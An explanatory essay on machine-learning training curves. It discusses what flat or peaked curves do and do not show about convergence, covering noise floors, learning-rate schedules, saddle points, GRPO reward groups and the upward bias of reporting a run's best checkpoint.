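# Can a stable training curve show that a learning method converges reliably?

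## What does a training curve record, and what would reliable convergence mean?

A training curve plots a machine-learning model's performance, measured as a loss or a score, against how long it has trained, measured in epochs or steps. Researchers use these curves to choose settings, catch overfitting and decide when to stop training. They also treat a score that rises and then levels off as evidence that the method converges. For example, *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a study of how much random choices matter in image classification, reports that the accuracy of its small classifier does not rise after epoch 25, "which means that the optimization converged". That study had 500 runs, but papers with a single run often draw the same conclusion, and some go further and call the convergence reliable. Whether a curve supports these claims depends on what it recorded and on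 what "converges" means.

### Training a small image classifier

One example is a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, such as aeroplane, cat and truck. CIFAR-10, a standard data set for this task, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The network is a function that turns an image into a probability for each class, using many adjustable numbers called weights. The loss measures how bad those probabilities are. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, averaged over images, so a confident right answer adds almost nothing to the loss and a confident wrong one adds a lot.

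Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the program draws a batch of images, say 128, and computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a little the other way:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

Here w(t) is the weights after t steps, g(t) is the batch gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Most training procedures lower η on a schedule. The procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because a batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient over all 50,000 images.

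About 390 such steps take the network once through the training set, which is one epoch. *Unified Regularity Measures for Sample-wise Learning and Generalization* (2021) trained a 110-layer network this way for 200 epochs, or some 78,000 steps, and came close to 93.53% accuracy, the best for that design. During training, a program can save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at that point. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. A recipe specifies the model, data, settings and training length, leaving only the random choices open. A run is one execution of a recipe. A method is a technique that many different recipes could use.

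Researchers compute gradients only on the training set. They usually hold back a few thousand more images as a validation set, which they use to compare settings and pick checkpoints, and keep the test set for the final evaluation. If they check the test set every epoch to choose a checkpoint, they are using it as a validation set. *Forget Me Not* (Stern, Corn and Weinshall, 2025) uses "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably, as do other papers.

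### What goes into the curve

Plotting the training loss usually takes no extra computation, because the program already computes the loss on every batch. It averages those losses over the epoch and plots the result. But the weights change after every batch, so the average mixes the losses of some 390 slightly different networks. The alternative is to stop at the end of the epoch and evaluate one fixed set of weights on all the data. *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) plots both curves for the same training procedure on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The running average is much smoother, so some of the smoothness in a typical loss curve comes from the averaging.

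Averaging over tasks has a similar effect. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) tracked a 13-billion-parameter language model over the last fifth of its checkpoints. Its overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.006. Seven of the eight task categories that make up that score had standard deviations between 0.012 and 0.029.

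What a training curve shows also depends on how often one measures. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether first training a language model on artificial bracket languages helps it later. For one model with 500 million parameters, the gain on a grammar test was 2.93 points at step 10,000. But the average over six checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 10,000 was −0.28 points, and only two of the six showed a gain. A curve that included only step 10,000 from that range would have shown a clear benefit.

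The number of test items also affects the curve. If a model's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy on n random items has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). At 94% accuracy, the standard error is 0.24 percentage points on 10,000 images and 0.75 on 1,000. Every checkpoint is tested on the same images, so part of this error shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. The rest makes the curve fluctuate, and these fluctuations can be mistaken for differences in model quality. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found pairs of CIFAR-10 training runs with different seeds whose test accuracy differed by more than a percentage point, and argued that nearly all of the gap came from the limited size of the test set.

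Smoothing is the last step in producing a curve, and captions often omit it. A moving average over epochs hides short drops, as does a mean over several runs, which can look steady even when every run is erratic. A newer technique averages the weights of neighbouring checkpoints and tests the merged model. Nishida and colleagues did this with up to 20 checkpoints at a time, and *MaP* (2025) reports that merging 4 to 8 steadies most benchmark scores. The resulting curve is a good guide to the trend, but it describes merged models, so it is not evidence that the individual checkpoints were steady. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), Chan, Fishman and colleagues ask researchers to state the smoothing settings, the evaluation frequency and the length of the runs whenever they report stability.

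### Five things called convergence

Even if the measurements are good and the curve is level, "it converged" could mean any of five things, and an ordinary plot of loss and score shows only two of them.

| What settles | What one would have to compute | On an ordinary curve? |
|---|---|---|
| The loss | its change over a stretch of checkpoints | yes |
| The gradient | its length over the full training set, which should approach zero | no, it needs its own plot |
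| The weights | the distance between w(t) and w(t+k), which should approach zero | no |
| The predictions | the share of items that get a different answer at t and t+k | no, it needs a record of every answer |
| The test score | its change over a stretch of checkpoints | yes |

If a network's weights stop changing, so does everything computed from them. But a level loss or score does not imply that the weights have stopped changing, although readers of training curves tend to infer this. The inference fails in several ways.

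In optimization theory, convergence has traditionally meant that the gradient approaches zero, as it does near a minimum of a smooth function. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 101-layer network on ImageNet, the loss stopped changing within each period of constant learning rate, but the gradient stayed about the same size. It still did not shrink when they extended one constant-rate run to 300 epochs. On CIFAR-10 the gradient did go to zero, which they expected because a network that fits its training set almost perfectly has little loss left to produce a gradient. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) similarly found that gradients shrank on CIFAR-10 for the better optimizers, hardly shrank for the language model GPT-2, and grew on ImageNet, although training was still making progress. So two of the five senses of convergence may well coincide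 for the small classifier, but we can't assume that they do for larger models.

The weights can change a lot while the training curve stays flat. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, argued that when the loss levels off, the weights are often still moving a long way through flat regions of weight space. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, trained five fully trained image networks for ten more epochs. Performance had converged, but the weights kept moving at a nearly constant speed and drifted further and further from where they had been. The clearest example is a toy regression in *GD doesn't make the cut* (2024), where the loss was identical to the last printed digit for 1,000 iterations while the size of the weights kept jumping between two bands.

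Does it matter if the weights wander? Often it does not, since many settings of the weights give the same function. Predictions are another matter, because users see them. Stern and colleagues give an identity that makes the problem plain. Let F be the share of test items that the network gets right at epoch e and wrong at the final epoch E, and G the share that it gets wrong at e and right at E. Then

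accuracy(E) = accuracy(e) + G − F

The curve shows only the difference G − F, so it is flat whenever the two are equal, whether both are zero or both are 7%. Two checkpoints at 93% accuracy can therefore agree on every image or disagree on up to 14% of them.

Real networks show such turnover. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) reports that only about 15,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images stay correctly classified after the network first gets them right. That count includes the turbulent early epochs, so it overstates the turnover on a late plateau. Stern and colleagues looked at the end of training and found that many of the test images a finished network gets wrong are ones it had got right for much of the run, even where test accuracy kept improving. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), Liu, Xie and colleagues compared two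 continuations of one language-model run that started with a minute difference in their weights. Both scored 56.0% on 200 two-choice questions but gave different answers to 28 of them, so each must have been right on 14 questions that the other got wrong.

A method can also converge in one of the two senses that a curve does display but not in the other. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied a simple classifier on data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. Its training error reaches zero and its training loss becomes tiny while the boundary is still turning very slowly towards its final position. The validation loss may rise during this time. A figure caption that reports convergence should therefore at least name the quantity that converged.

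### Reliable convergence as a probability

For someone who wants to use a recipe, the useful sense is narrower than any of the five. The user wants to know whether the next run will reach a good score and keep it. Let S(t) be the score of a run at checkpoint t and E its last epoch. Choose a level L, a deadline T and a margin d. A run succeeds if it reaches S ≥ L at some epoch no later than T, and from then until E never falls below L − d. The reliability of the recipe is

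p = the probability that a new run succeeds

where the probability ranges over seeds and whatever other randomness the recipe leaves open. The recipe converges reliably if p is high. How high it must be depends on what a failed run costs.

With the small classifier, one might set L = 93%, T = 150, d = 0.5 points and E = 200. A run that reaches 93.1% at epoch 130 and never again drops below 92.5% succeeds. A run that reaches 93.6% at epoch 120 but spends its last fifty epochs near 91.8% fails, despite its higher peak. A run that settles at 90% and stays perfectly flat also fails, so flatness alone cannot be the criterion. The researcher has to choose these values before seeing the curve, because L can always be set just below wherever the curve ended up. And d should be larger than the evaluation noise, or good runs will fail by chance.

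The definition combines stability within a run and reproducibility across runs, which Chan and colleagues measure separately. They also offer a stricter measure of stability, the drawdown, which is the fall from the highest score so far. The margin d, by contrast, allows a fall from a lucky peak as long as the score stays at the required level. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) have a similar standard in mind in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, where they recommend very long experiments to find out whether a learner can reach near-optimal performance and "stably remain" there.

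The seed is random, so a published curve is one random draw from the distribution of curves that the recipe can produce. Patterson and colleagues compare a run to a single laboratory rat and a recipe to the rat's subspecies, because watching one rat in a maze isn't enough to describe the subspecies. They trained 1,000 copies of DQN, a well-known reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a task in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill. The average final score was about −425, and the most likely score for a single run was about −450. Some runs reached −250, so a paper that used one seed could have reported a score far from the average.

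Extra checkpoints from the same run do not help estimate p, the probability that a run converges. Two hundred measurements of one run still count as one trial with one success, and a recipe that fails half the time would produce that result half the time.

### From a level score to a reliable method

The usual conclusion, then, takes three steps, and each needs evidence of its own.

Inferring from a level score that a run has settled assumes that the score was steady between the plotted points as well as at them, and that it would have stayed steady if training had continued. How the score was measured and smoothed affects whether this inference is sound. The reason the curve went flat also matters, because a learning rate that shrinks towards zero will halt any run, good or bad.

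Concluding from one settled run that the training method settles reliably assumes that other seeds would have done the same. This is defensible if the long-run average of the loss is the same from almost any starting weights, because one long enough run would then reveal the average for all of them. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022) make that assumption in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*. They support it with four runs of an image network on CIFAR-10. The weights took quite different paths in these runs, but the test accuracies settled into the same range. Four runs are limited evidence, however, and the researchers expect that with a small learning rate different starts can lead to different averages.

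The last step, from a settled recipe to a reliable method, requires evidence from settings, data and models that the experiment didn't test. In Patterson and colleagues' terms, this is the step from the subspecies to the species. Running more seeds doesn't provide that evidence, because even a thousand good runs of the CIFAR-10 recipe at one learning rate don't show what would happen at twice that rate or on other photographs.

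## Does a flat curve mean that training has finished?

A flat curve does not necessarily mean that training has finished. A curve flattens whenever the average training step stops changing the plotted quantity. This happens when the model has nothing left to learn, but it can also happen for several other reasons. In most of those cases, changing the training procedure or the plot would make the curve move again.

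### Noise at a constant learning rate

Take a model with a single weight w and the loss hw²/2, a parabola with its minimum at w = 0. The curvature h sets how steep the sides are. The exact gradient is hw, and random noise with mean zero and variance s² stands in for the effect of using batches. One step with learning rate η is then

w(t+1) = (1 − ηh) · w(t) − η · noise

The first term shrinks the old error and the second adds a new one. If ηh lies between 0 and 2, the starting point soon stops mattering, and the variance V of the weight settles where the two effects balance:

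V = (1 − ηh)² · V + η²s², so V = ηs² / (h(2 − ηh))

The average loss is hV/2, which means that it levels off at

ηs² / (2(2 − ηh))

With h = s = 1, this floor is 0.026 at η = 0.1 and 0.0025 at η = 0.01, although the lowest possible loss is zero in both cases. The height of the plateau therefore depends on the step size. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same floor and points out that longer training cannot remove it. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) includes the batch size in the formula, in which doubling the batch size halves the floor.

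A lower learning rate makes training slower, though. Starting from w = 1, where the loss is 0.5, a run at η = 0.1 reaches an average loss of 0.027 by step 30 and is practically flat after that. At η = 0.01, the average is still 0.18 at step 50, and the run needs about 500 steps to reach its floor. Someone who compared the two at step 50 would pick η = 0.1, even though its final loss is higher.

The weight itself never settles. At η = 0.1 it fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 0.23, while its average loss stays the same. Lipton saw similar movement in a network with about 820,000 weights, trained for 200 epochs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The error had reached 0.000 by epoch 100 in every run, but the weights kept moving for the remaining 100. MNIST is easy enough for a network to fit almost perfectly, and Lipton suspected that on harder data the weights might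 stop moving.

ImageNet experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a flat curve does not mean training has finished. In a 300-epoch run, the loss made no clear progress after about epoch 50, even though the gradient never shrank. They saw the same in a language model, Transformer-XL. They propose that the weights keep moving but settle into a distribution, spending a fixed share of the time in each region, so the loss averaged over time stops changing. They prove that the average change in loss shrinks towards zero under fairly mild conditions, but the proof does not establish how low the loss is when it flattens.

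### Progress that the noise hides

A loss curve can also look flat while the model is still learning. Suppose the toy model has a second weight, v, with a curvature of only 0.001 and no noise, which starts at v = 10 and adds 0.05 to the loss. At η = 0.1, that contribution shrinks by 2% in 100 steps, or about 0.001. The noisy weight makes the loss fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.037, so the curve looks flat over any 100 steps, but after 10,000 steps 86% of v's contribution has gone.

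Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, propose that language-model training resembles this on a much larger scale. They picture the loss as a steep valley with a river at the bottom. A high learning rate makes the weights bounce between the hillsides, which keeps the loss high but also moves the weights quickly downstream. The warmup-stable-decay schedule raises the learning rate over a short warmup, holds it constant for most of the run and then cuts it quickly. In models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, the loss stayed high through the constant phase and fell sharply once the learning rate dropped.

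One of their measurements directly supports the valley picture. They computed the loss along a straight line between two checkpoints. The loss dipped in the middle when both checkpoints came from the constant phase, as expected for points on opposite sides of a valley. It fell steadily from one checkpoint to the other when both came from the decay phase. However, their theorems assume that the valley exists, which they derive only for a toy language model.

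This kind of plateau easily misleads people. In the run that *Daedalus-150M* (2026) describes, the loss of a small language model barely moved between about step 20,000 and step 68,461, while the learning rate was at its peak. An observer took this for a stall, but the plan from the start was to get nearly all of the remaining improvement from the decay phase. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that the loss improves much faster as soon as the learning rate begins to fall.

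*How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019) argues that once the loss levels off, further training at the same learning rate has no effect, so one should lower the rate at once. Wen and colleagues instead recommend keeping the rate high for as long as possible. Either can be right in the toy model. Waiting is useless if only the noisy weight matters, but it helps if v still has a long way to go, even though the curve doesn't show the progress. To find out which case applies, one can lower the rate from an early point on the plateau and again from a late one, and compare where the two branches end.

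### A learning rate that runs out

Lowering the learning rate reduces noise, but if the rate falls too fast, the weights stop moving before they reach the minimum. Suppose training on the parabola starts at w = 1 again, this time without noise, and the rate begins at 0.1 and falls by 10% at every step. The rates add up to only 1, so the weight stops near 0.36 and the loss near 0.064, however many steps follow. The training curve is then flat, even though the slope of the parabola at that weight is still about 0.36.

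Hu and colleagues give the standard conditions for avoiding this. The sum of the learning rates must grow without limit, so that the weights can move as far as they need to, and the sum of their squares must stay finite, so that the effect of the noise dies away. A rate that falls like 1/t meets both conditions. Chandramoorthy and colleagues warn that a rapidly vanishing rate can force convergence to arbitrary points, whatever the loss there.

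Real runs are finite, so no schedule meets the conditions literally. Many schedules lower the learning rate along a cosine curve, from a peak to nearly zero at a planned last step. During the last tenth of a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the rate is below 2.5% of its peak. Such a schedule is therefore expected to flatten the training curve somewhat at the end, and *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* finds that improvement slows there.

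Such a schedule also affects how to read the middle of the curve. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) explains that a checkpoint halfway through a cosine run does not match the midpoint of a run planned to be twice as long, because the two had different learning rates all along. It adds that one method can lead while the rate is high and another can gain more from the decay. *ZEMA* (2026), which compares two optimizers over 3.2 billion tokens (word pieces) of text, cautions that its scores at 0.4 billion tokens are not what a run planned to end there would have reached. Validation results were still improving at its final checkpoint, so the model could have learned more even after the full schedule.

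### Saddle points

A saddle point is a place where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction, like the top of a mountain pass. Training steps near a saddle point are tiny because the gradient is tiny. Suppose the loss in the downhill direction is −u²/2, the learning rate is 0.01, and the weight u starts at 0.000001, with the saddle at 0. Each step multiplies u by 1.01. The loss falls by about 0.0002 in the first 1,000 steps and by 0.5 in the next 390. A plotted curve would look flat before the drop, with no sign that it was coming.

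Two theoretical results suggest that such runs don't end at a saddle point. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, prove that under mild conditions gradient descent does not converge to an ordinary saddle point, except from a set of starting points with zero probability. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) proves a similar result for a class of saddle points that the usual theorems don't cover. But neither result limits how long the escape takes. In the example above, starting a thousand times closer would add about 700 steps.

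Long flat starts do occur in practice. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) trained small attention networks, the building blocks of language models, to solve regression problems from examples in their input. With some seeds, the loss barely fell for a very long time and then dropped suddenly to the target level. A version with two attention heads in parallel converged quickly and robustly. A saddle region would explain this pattern, though a sudden drop alone doesn't prove that there was one. A researcher who had stopped one of the slow runs early would have blamed the method for a plateau that didn't occur with other seeds.

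### Scores that cannot move, and smoothing that hides movement

Sometimes a curve is flat because the chosen score doesn't reflect changes in the model. Accuracy counts only whether an answer is right or wrong, so if a two-class network raises its probability for the correct class from 0.51 to 0.99, its accuracy stays the same, even though its cross-entropy loss on that item falls from 0.67 to 0.01. Lipton's error of 0.000 is a similar case, because it could not show any later improvement.

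A curve can also stay flat near zero while the model is still improving. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row and the grader gives credit only for a complete solution. If the steps succeed independently, raising the success rate of each from 30% to 50% raises the expected score from 0.0006% to 0.1%. The score on a 500-problem test would probably be zero at both rates. At 90% per step, the expected score is 35%, so the curve would appear to jump.

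Smoothing can make a curve look flatter than the recorded loss. *Screening Is Enough* (2026), which compares a new network design with a standard one, plots training loss as a moving average over 256 steps. This average reduces independent step-to-step noise by a factor of 16, but it also turns a ten-step spike of height 1 into a bump of about 0.04. The caption gives the window length and includes a warning that runs which diverged may lie entirely outside the plotted range. Without that warning, a reader could easily assume the plot shows every run.

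### Reinforcement learning with nothing to compare

Language models that learn to reason often get their final training from reinforcement learning, in which a program grades the model's own answers. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another. The training signal for an answer with reward r is

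A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with positive A more likely and answers with negative A less likely. If all the answers earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero, and implementations set A to zero to avoid dividing by zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the gradient from rewards is then zero, whether the answers were all right or all wrong.

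If a model solves a question with probability q and gives eight independent answers, all eight receive the same reward with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. That is under 1% at q = 0.5, but 43% at q = 0.9 or 0.1, and 66% at q = 0.95 or 0.05. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of one GRPO run on mathematics problems with eight answers per question. Of the run's 16,882 training steps, 58.77% produced groups with identical rewards, and the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late.

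Some of the rise that they treat as a worsening failure may reflect success, because a model that improves will answer more questions correctly every time. The average reward does not always show whether the rise reflects success or failure. For example, if a model always solves half of its questions and never solves the other half, the reward stays at exactly 0.5. No question supplies a gradient, so continuing with the same questions and the same algorithm won't change the reward.

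The weights can still change while the curve is flat. GRPO often includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and this penalty has its own gradient. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 problems that a small model had solved in all 512 attempts or in none. During training on these problems, the reward signal vanished and the penalty dominated the updates.

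It therefore helps to track, alongside the reward curve, the share of questions whose answers earn different rewards, which *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines as a measure of usable signal. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) lists variation within groups among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero, along with the code that extracts the final answer. Larger groups make it easier to tell rare success from none. At q = 0.05, the chance that all answers earn the same reward falls from 66% with eight answers to about 4% with 64.

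### Oscillating curves that are still going down

A jagged curve does not necessarily mean that training has failed to converge. On the parabola, each noiseless step multiplies w by 1 − ηh. Once the learning rate η exceeds 2/h, each step carries the weight past the minimum to a point farther away than before, and the loss grows without limit. In classical theory, the learning rate must therefore stay below 2 divided by the largest curvature, called the sharpness.

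Neural networks often train beyond that limit. Cohen and colleagues described the pattern in 2021 and named it the edge of stability. Under gradient descent on the full training set, which has no batch noise, the sharpness often rises to about 2/η and hovers there. The loss goes up and down in the short run but falls in the long run. Ahn and colleagues reproduced this with a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. When they removed the network's nonlinear functions, training diverged at the same step size.

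They give a two-weight example of how a run can survive such steps. The loss is (a · tanh b)², and training starts at a = 13 and b = 0.01 with a learning rate of 2/150. The sharpness at the nearest minimum is 2 · 13² = 338, more than twice the stability limit of 150 for this learning rate, so the run cannot settle there. Because tanh flattens out, b oscillates without diverging, and the oscillation reduces a until the run settles at a minimum with a sharpness of about 150.

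A short stretch of such a curve is a poor guide to progress. Ahn and colleagues also trained with random batches of 32 images and calculated how much an average step would change the full training loss. At most measurements the average step did not lower it, although the loss clearly fell over the whole run. Training can also be irregular without random batches. In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) trained a network of 83 weights to classify iris flowers, using all the training data at every step, and found signs of regular or chaotic paths depending on the learning rate.

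Smoothing can also make an oscillating run look settled. Zhang and colleagues ran gradient descent with a step size of 0.04 on a wavy surface where the limit was 0.02. The weights ended up jumping among a handful of points indefinitely. The loss at each step kept oscillating, but its running average levelled off.

### Late changes: grokking and double descent

The best-known example of a late jump comes from Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who called it grokking. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to complete arithmetic tables such as division modulo 97, using half of the table as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. Someone who stopped training at step 50,000 would have seen two flat curves and might have concluded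 that the network could only memorise.

Rounding errors can keep such a plateau going. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues found that without regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, the network's outputs can grow so large that rounding errors wipe out the gradient on the training data, and the plateau never ends. When they changed the calculation to avoid those errors, the networks generalised without regularisation.

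*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* reports something similar in a regression task, where the test loss first rose steeply and then dropped almost to its target of 0.2. These results come from small models on artificial tasks. They show that a late jump is possible, but not how often one follows a flat validation curve on ordinary data.

In epoch-wise double descent, the curve changes direction more slowly. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs after giving 20% of the training images random labels. In large networks the test error fell, rose while the network was fitting the wrong labels, and then fell again. Medium-sized networks had no second fall, so stopping early was best for them. The curve is briefly level each time it changes direction, and a level stretch at the first low point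 looks much like one at the end of training. Label noise made the effect much stronger, so there is less reason to expect it on clean data.

### Telling the cases apart

Most of these causes respond differently to a change in the run or in the plot:

| Possible cause of a flat curve | What to try | Expected result if it is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at a constant rate | lower the rate on a copy of the run | the loss drops |
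| A rate that fell too soon | repeat the run with a longer schedule | the final loss is lower |
| A saddle or a shallow direction | train longer at the same rate | the loss eventually falls |
| A saturated score | plot the loss, or use a harder or easier test | the new curve still moves |
| Smoothing | plot every raw value | swings or drops appear |
| Equal rewards within groups | count questions with mixed rewards | few or none remain |

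Lowering the learning rate is usually the easiest of the training experiments to run, because it doesn't have to disturb the main run. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this for a large language model by copying the run at a chosen point and lowering the rate to zero on the copy only, while the original continues. The decay must be long enough, since its length mattered much more in the report's trials than whether the rate ended at zero or slightly above.

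A single copy can still give a misleading result when the score is noisy. Hu and colleagues started the same 40,000-step decay from five points in the training of an image generator and evaluated running averages of the weights. Image quality improved in four of the five cases and got slightly worse in the other. The averaging complicates the test because it removes much of the noise before any decay begins. On the parabola at η = 0.1, an average that keeps 99% of its old value at each step lowers the floor from 0.026 to about 0.002, roughly as much as cutting the rate tenfold would.

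Training longer is informative only if the steps are still large enough to change the model appreciably. After a cosine schedule ends, extra epochs at a learning rate near zero will leave the curve flat whether or not training has finished. Raising the rate again is not a reliable test either. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) notes that runs resumed after the end of a cosine schedule do worse than runs that use a full-length schedule from the start. The fair comparison is a new run with a longer schedule, which takes more compute.

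The gradient norm, or length of the gradient, doesn't reliably show whether training has finished. A norm near zero can mean that the run has finished, but it can also come from a saddle point, a group of equal rewards or a rounding failure. A large norm doesn't show that the loss could fall much at the current learning rate. Zhang and colleagues found larger gradients at smaller learning rates. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) shows a language model with 120 million weights whose gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training. He traces this to weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. In layers that rescale their outputs, weight decay pushes the ratio of gradient size to weight size towards √(2λ/η), where λ is the strength of the decay and η is the learning rate, so the ratio rises as the learning rate falls.

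Many programs also clip gradients, shrinking any gradient whose norm exceeds a set limit. Clipping hides spikes, so the plot should show the norm before clipping, as in *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026). That paper treats an isolated spike as probably the result of a difficult batch. Steady growth in the norm, or a rise together with the validation loss, would count as evidence of instability.

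Finally, one can save the model's answers at two checkpoints and count how many differ. If many differ while accuracy stays level, the model is still changing. If almost none differ, either the model has settled or the learning rate is too low to change it much, so the learning rate at those checkpoints is the first thing to check.

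## What is a peak worth if later epochs do not hold it?

Many training curves peak and then fall, and papers often report the peak. The classifier run that reached 93.6% at epoch 120 and then spent its last fifty epochs near 91.8% could easily appear in a results table as 93.6%. That figure may be too high because the model was lucky on the test at that checkpoint. It may also be accurate, with further training having made the model worse. It matters which explanation is right, because in the second case a copy of the model saved at epoch 120 is still useful.

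### Why the best of many noisy scores is too high

Suppose a run has K checkpoints that are all equally good, with a true success rate a, and a researcher tests each on n episodes of its own. Each score is a plus an error, whose standard error e is again √(a(1 − a)/n). The highest score goes to the checkpoint with the luckiest error. For errors that are roughly normal, its expected value is

a + κ(K) · e

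where κ(K) is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, give the derivation. If F(x) is the probability that one draw is at most x, then all K draws are at most x with probability F(x)ᴷ. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and its mean is

κ(K) = ∫ x · K · f(x) · F(x)ᴷ⁻¹ dx

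where f is the density of a single draw. The result is 1.16 for five checkpoints, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and 2.43 for 80.

If 20 checkpoints each have a true success rate of 50% and each is tested on 100 episodes, the standard error of each measured rate is 5 points, and the best checkpoint will score about 59% on average. This upward bias grows with the number of checkpoints tested and shrinks with the number of episodes per checkpoint. Dividing the same 2,000 episodes among five checkpoints, with 400 episodes each, would reduce the bias from 9.3 points to 2.9.

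The bias also affects any criterion based on whether a run ever reached a given level. A run whose true score stays at 50% has about a 7% chance of scoring 58% or more at any one checkpoint. Over 20 independent checkpoints, it has about a 75% chance of doing so at least once.

Real checkpoints usually face the same test episodes, and the error that they share doesn't help one checkpoint beat another. Only the rest of the error feeds the bias, as Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, show in a model of selection under noise. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected maximum becomes

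a + κ(K) · e · √(1 − ρ)

In the example with 20 checkpoints, the bias falls from 9.3 points to 6.6 at ρ = 0.5 and to 3.0 at ρ = 0.9. Slepian's lemma is more general and does not require equal correlations. As *A correlation inequality for the expectations of norms of stable vectors* states it, raising the correlations between normal variables while keeping their variances fixed cannot raise their expected maximum.

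The figure of 1.87 standard errors assumes that the errors are normally distributed. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) proves a limit for errors of any distribution, provided that no two are negatively correlated. For K errors with the same standard error e, the bias is at most (K − 1)/√K · e, which is 4.25 standard errors for 20 checkpoints, or 21 points in the example. Reaching that limit requires an unusual distribution in which one randomly chosen checkpoint always gets a large boost. An average over 100 episodes is close to normal, so 1.87 is more realistic.

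So far we have assumed that all checkpoints are equally good. If their true success rates instead vary with standard deviation s, and their errors are independent, the peak's expected lead over the average checkpoint is κ(K) · √(s² + e²). Under Hu and Tang's model, a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of this lead is real. With s and e both at 5 points and 20 checkpoints, the expected lead is 13.2 points, of which 6.6 are real and 6.6 are luck. Luck adds less than the earlier 9.3 points because the checkpoint with the highest score now owes part of its lead to a higher true success rate.

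### Peaks and endings in BiGym 2.0

*BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for several robot-learning methods. In this benchmark, a simulated humanoid robot does household tasks, nine of which are in the main comparison. ACT and Diffusion Policy (DP) learn by imitating human demonstrations, while CQN-AS and DEAS combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained each method three times on every task, for 101,000 updates or environment steps, and tested about 20 checkpoints per run on 100 episodes each.

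In the table below, the peak is the score of each run's best checkpoint, and the other figure is the average score of its last five checkpoints. Both are success rates in per cent, averaged over the three runs.

| Task and measure | ACT | DP | CQN-AS | DEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-task average, peak | 74.0 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 54.4 |
| Nine-task average, last five | 67.9 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 40.8 |
| Moving a plate, peak | 70.0 | 67.3 | 53.3 | 34.7 |
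| Moving a plate, last five | 60.1 | 61.7 | 48.2 | 26.8 |
| Closing a dishwasher, peak | 100.0 | 60.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| Closing a dishwasher, last five | 93.3 | 50.9 | 78.1 | 27.2 |

On average, final scores were below their peak by 5.5 points for DP, 6.1 for ACT, 8.7 for CQN-AS and 13.6 for DEAS. The researchers left a fifth method, DrQ-v2+, out of this comparison because it succeeded at closing a drawer but ended at 0% on the other eight tasks.

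Luck could explain much of a typical gap. At a success rate of 60%, the standard error on 100 episodes is 4.9 points. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their results independent, the best score would be about 9 points above the true success rate. On the plate-moving task, the gap was 9.9 points for ACT and 5.7 for DP. However, all checkpoints were tested from the same 100 starting positions, so the true bias is probably below 9 points and some of ACT's gap is probably real.

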